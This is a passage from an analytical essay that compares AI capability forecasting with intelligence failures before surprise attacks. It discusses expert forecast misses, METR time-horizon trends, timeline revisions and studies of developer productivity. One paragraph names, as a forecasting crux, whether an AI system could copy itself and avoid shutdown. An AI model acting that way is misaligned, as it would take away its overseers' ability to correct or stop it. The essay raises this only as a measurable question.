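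In 2025 the panel also considered whether AI would substantially assist in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. Experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 60 percent. The top quarter said at least 81 percent, and the bottom quarter said 30 percent or less. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list.

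Sixty percent was a reasonable forecast for a solution by 2040, but the solution came surprisingly early. If the experts had spread their 60 percent evenly over the years to 2040, they would have given about a 5 percent chance of a solution by November 2026, and most of them presumably thought later years more likely. Someone at 30 percent would have given about 3 percent. People with such priors should now revise many of their other beliefs about AI and mathematics. The panel's next answers on the subject will show whether they have.

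The institute found a similar miss in its study of AI and virology, where experts gave future dates for a test result that models had reportedly reached by the time the study appeared. As in the tournament, participants started with a prior that was too low. The study did not track whether they then revised their forecasts.

### What skeptics said would change their minds

An earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, published in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", came closer to Ben-Zvi's question. It brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. The other eleven, nine of them superforecasters, doubted it. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds.

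Hardly anyone changed their forecast much. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited events outside the discussion, saying that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after GPT-4 came out.

By the standard used for the wars, these people reviewed the assumption properly and kept it. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. They may still be wrong, but the cause would be poor judgement rather than a failure to reassess.

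The cruxes, or questions whose answers could change the forecasts, are more useful than the median forecasts. The skeptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups. Neither group considered progress in many ordinary AI capabilities a strong crux.

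So a skeptic who keeps her view of catastrophe after an Olympiad medal or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not necessarily ignoring evidence against it, since she may have said in 2023 that such results would not count for much. Unlike AMAN's analysts, who never wrote down in September 1973 what an evacuation of Soviet families would mean, these forecasters recorded in advance which results would matter. They will be open to Ben-Zvi's charge if METR reports the abilities they named and they do not change their estimates.

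### Claims that progress would stop or slow

Claims that AI progress will hit a limit are easiest to judge when they include a date. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. A reader called β-redex replied that this was strong evidence against the *AI 2027* scenario, whose steepest curve passed four hours at the end of 2025. The reader could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

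No model reached 3 hours and 20 minutes, eight times the original 25, in 2025, and the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026. In May, Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The claim was right about 2025, but anyone who took it as a sign that rapid growth was over would have been wrong within months. AMAN's forecast of a quiet May in 1973 was similarly right, and gave as little support to the belief behind it.

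*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had been raising their spending on it very fast, and they could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their total computing. This argument is sensible and similar to the tournament team's point about the cost of training runs.

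The slowdown had not come by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The prediction has another year to run. If the pace is still tenfold at the end of 2027, its author will have to find a new reason or drop the conclusion. That choice will be a fair test of whether the conclusion depended on the reason first given for it.

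Other critics discount the results without setting a limit. In September 2026 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender published an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (Gebru and Bender 2026), telling readers not to fall for AI companies' hype. They argued that the summer's hacking incidents resulted mainly from poor security, and that the mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they looked.

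Critics who said that a model had only reassembled known results were lowering the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, because a fairly limited machine might have done the same. This objection is legitimate when someone has checked the particular result, and companies with shares to sell do have reasons to exaggerate. It becomes Zeira's mistake when a critic applies it to each new result because she is already sure that the machines are limited. The objection is harder to repeat in the same form for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried and failed to prove since 1859.

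### Forecasters who revised in both directions

Some people expected faster AI progress in 2025 than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled that he had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Those arguments implied that by August a model might complete eight-hour tasks half the time, but GPT-5 reached that success rate only on tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

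Ajeya Cotra soon decided that her January forecast, a median of 24 hours for the best 50 percent horizon at the end of 2026, was too low. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looked beyond that estimate to the individual tasks. The model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. She raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

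She revised her forecast promptly and candidly in March and explained why, but the revision may have been a mistake. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Her January forecast was close to that figure, while her March forecast was nearly four times as high. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between, and an hour-long task in the new set may be harder than one in the old set. Still, someone who responds quickly to evidence can overshoot, and a theory of surprise based on cases of stubbornness does little to explain that.

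The AI Futures Project has the longest public record of revisions. Over 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for advanced AI later, and in April 2026 they moved them earlier. Their milestone was the arrival of an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the April revision, Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

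They gave several reasons, two of which accounted for much of the revision. They now thought METR's time horizons were doubling faster, and Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The faster doubling came from data, while the lower requirement rested on an informed impression. The project listed the two reasons separately, so readers can discount the second without discounting the first.

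The forecasters revised their timelines slightly further in the summer, then made a much larger revision. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had caused most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August even Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had put only a 50 percent chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By the time of the update, all of them thought one was likely in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

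This record is so far only weak evidence of under-reaction. The three revisions of 2026 were all toward sooner dates, but if each direction were equally likely, three revisions would agree one time in four. The revisions of 2025 were toward later dates. Many other forecasters also moved later in 2025 and sooner in early 2026, which suggests that they were all responding to the same news. If the next four or five revisions are also toward sooner dates, there will be a serious case for under-reaction.

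The November revision could just as easily be an over-reaction. It relies heavily on one estimate with a wide range, and according to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from the report. Outsiders are being asked to trust a conclusion without seeing its sources, as the French were in early 2022. The Americans turned out to be right then, which is some reason not to dismiss METR's conclusion, but that precedent can't replace seeing the data.

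### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI models from early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19 percent. They had expected AI to make them about 24 percent faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

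The developers in METR's study used AI tools for hours but hardly changed their estimate of how much the tools helped. This is the clearest case in the debate about AI of an assumption, here that AI helps, surviving contrary experience. But no developer could compare the same task with and without AI, because a task is already familiar the second time. Perhaps the work felt easier and they took that for speed. The evidence against their belief was in METR's timings, so they could not recognise it from their own work.

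The result was soon out of date. METR's 2026 follow-up suggested that developers worked roughly 4 to 20 percent faster with AI. METR thought even that range was too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study in which they would sometimes have to work without it.

That November METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered one task and had no group working without AI, so its result can't be compared directly with the 19 percent. But a skeptic who still cites the 2025 trial as proof that AI slows programmers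 down is relying on old information, as AMAN did with its reports of what Egypt's generals had thought in 1971.

### The four conditions

AI forecasters as a group probably do not meet even the first of the four conditions. Few have stated a firm ceiling, and the experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks implies a slowdown, with no reason given. The people who do argue for limits, such as Gebru and Bender, are mostly not the ones answering the surveys.

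The second condition mostly holds, since anyone can read METR's results on the day they appear. But forecasters don't see the companies' unreleased models, and they can read only parts of reports like the one on Anthropic.

The institute surveys its panel repeatedly, which prompts members to reassess their views. They have raised their estimates of AI's long-run impact, and nobody can show that they raised them too little. Their forecasts of particular results have been too low more than once, so the natural check is whether they raise the next set enough. Between the surveys of late 2025 and spring 2026, scores on one fast-moving benchmark had already exceeded the median expert's forecast, yet the panel then gave a forecast for another benchmark that matched the old, slower trend. This suggests that the panel may not revise enough, but the two benchmarks measure different things and the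 institute has not published a comparison of the same people's answers.

The fourth condition is that a change of mind would have changed the response, and here the AI forecasts are only a weak parallel. Zeira's estimate kept Israel's reserves at home, whereas no comparable decision depends on the panel's median. Governments and companies may read it, but nobody has traced a choice about AI safety or regulation to a forecast that was too low.

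### Where the comparison with war breaks down

An enemy planning a surprise attack picks the date, hides it and watches the defender. Sinwar, for example, could postpone when he saw extra battalions arrive. AI forecasters face no opponent who times results to catch them off guard, so a month without notable results is better evidence of slow progress than a quiet border is of peace. Companies do sometimes hold back a strong model or keep a result private, and they have commercial reasons both to boast and to conceal. That makes the evidence patchier, but it differs from the deception Whaley described, in which someone builds a false story around what the victim already believes.

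AI forecasters also get results often. A defense ministry might face one serious build-up in a decade, and the Israeli generals of 1973 had no event before the battle that forced them to review what they thought of the Egyptian army. An AI forecaster can check several predictions a month and learn whether she tends to guess high or low. Having to review her views this often ought to make slow changes in capability much harder to miss.

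Performance on METR's tasks may be the wrong thing to measure, because the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check for success. METR reports that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work. Naam compared the reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI tasks inside their own companies. At the same 80 percent success rate, he found horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible for anyone. Allowing for that would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

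Other tests of real work had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two led Epoch's index of benchmark scores. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

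The steps on the time-horizon scale are uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The gains of 2026 came above the half-hour mark, which makes them more impressive than the same multiples in earlier years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation he tried, but that errors in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Estimates of the speed of progress are thus more reliable than any statement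 that AI can now do a day's work.

A forecast of METR's published number is right or wrong whatever the number means, but what it means affects what a forecaster should conclude after missing. Benchmark scores are like counts of tanks, accurate and easy to obtain, while the ability to finish a messy project is closer to the qualities of an army that photographs don't show. In 2022 American analysts counted Russia's tanks correctly but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall in three days. After a surprise, a forecaster may therefore have good reason to raise her estimate of AI's effect on real work by much less than her estimate of benchmark scores.

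She may also be protecting a belief by applying it to something harder to test. Having her forecast the real work too, with numbers and dates, would show whether she is. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish success rates for tasks inside their own companies, and the panel could forecast those as easily as it forecasts METR's.
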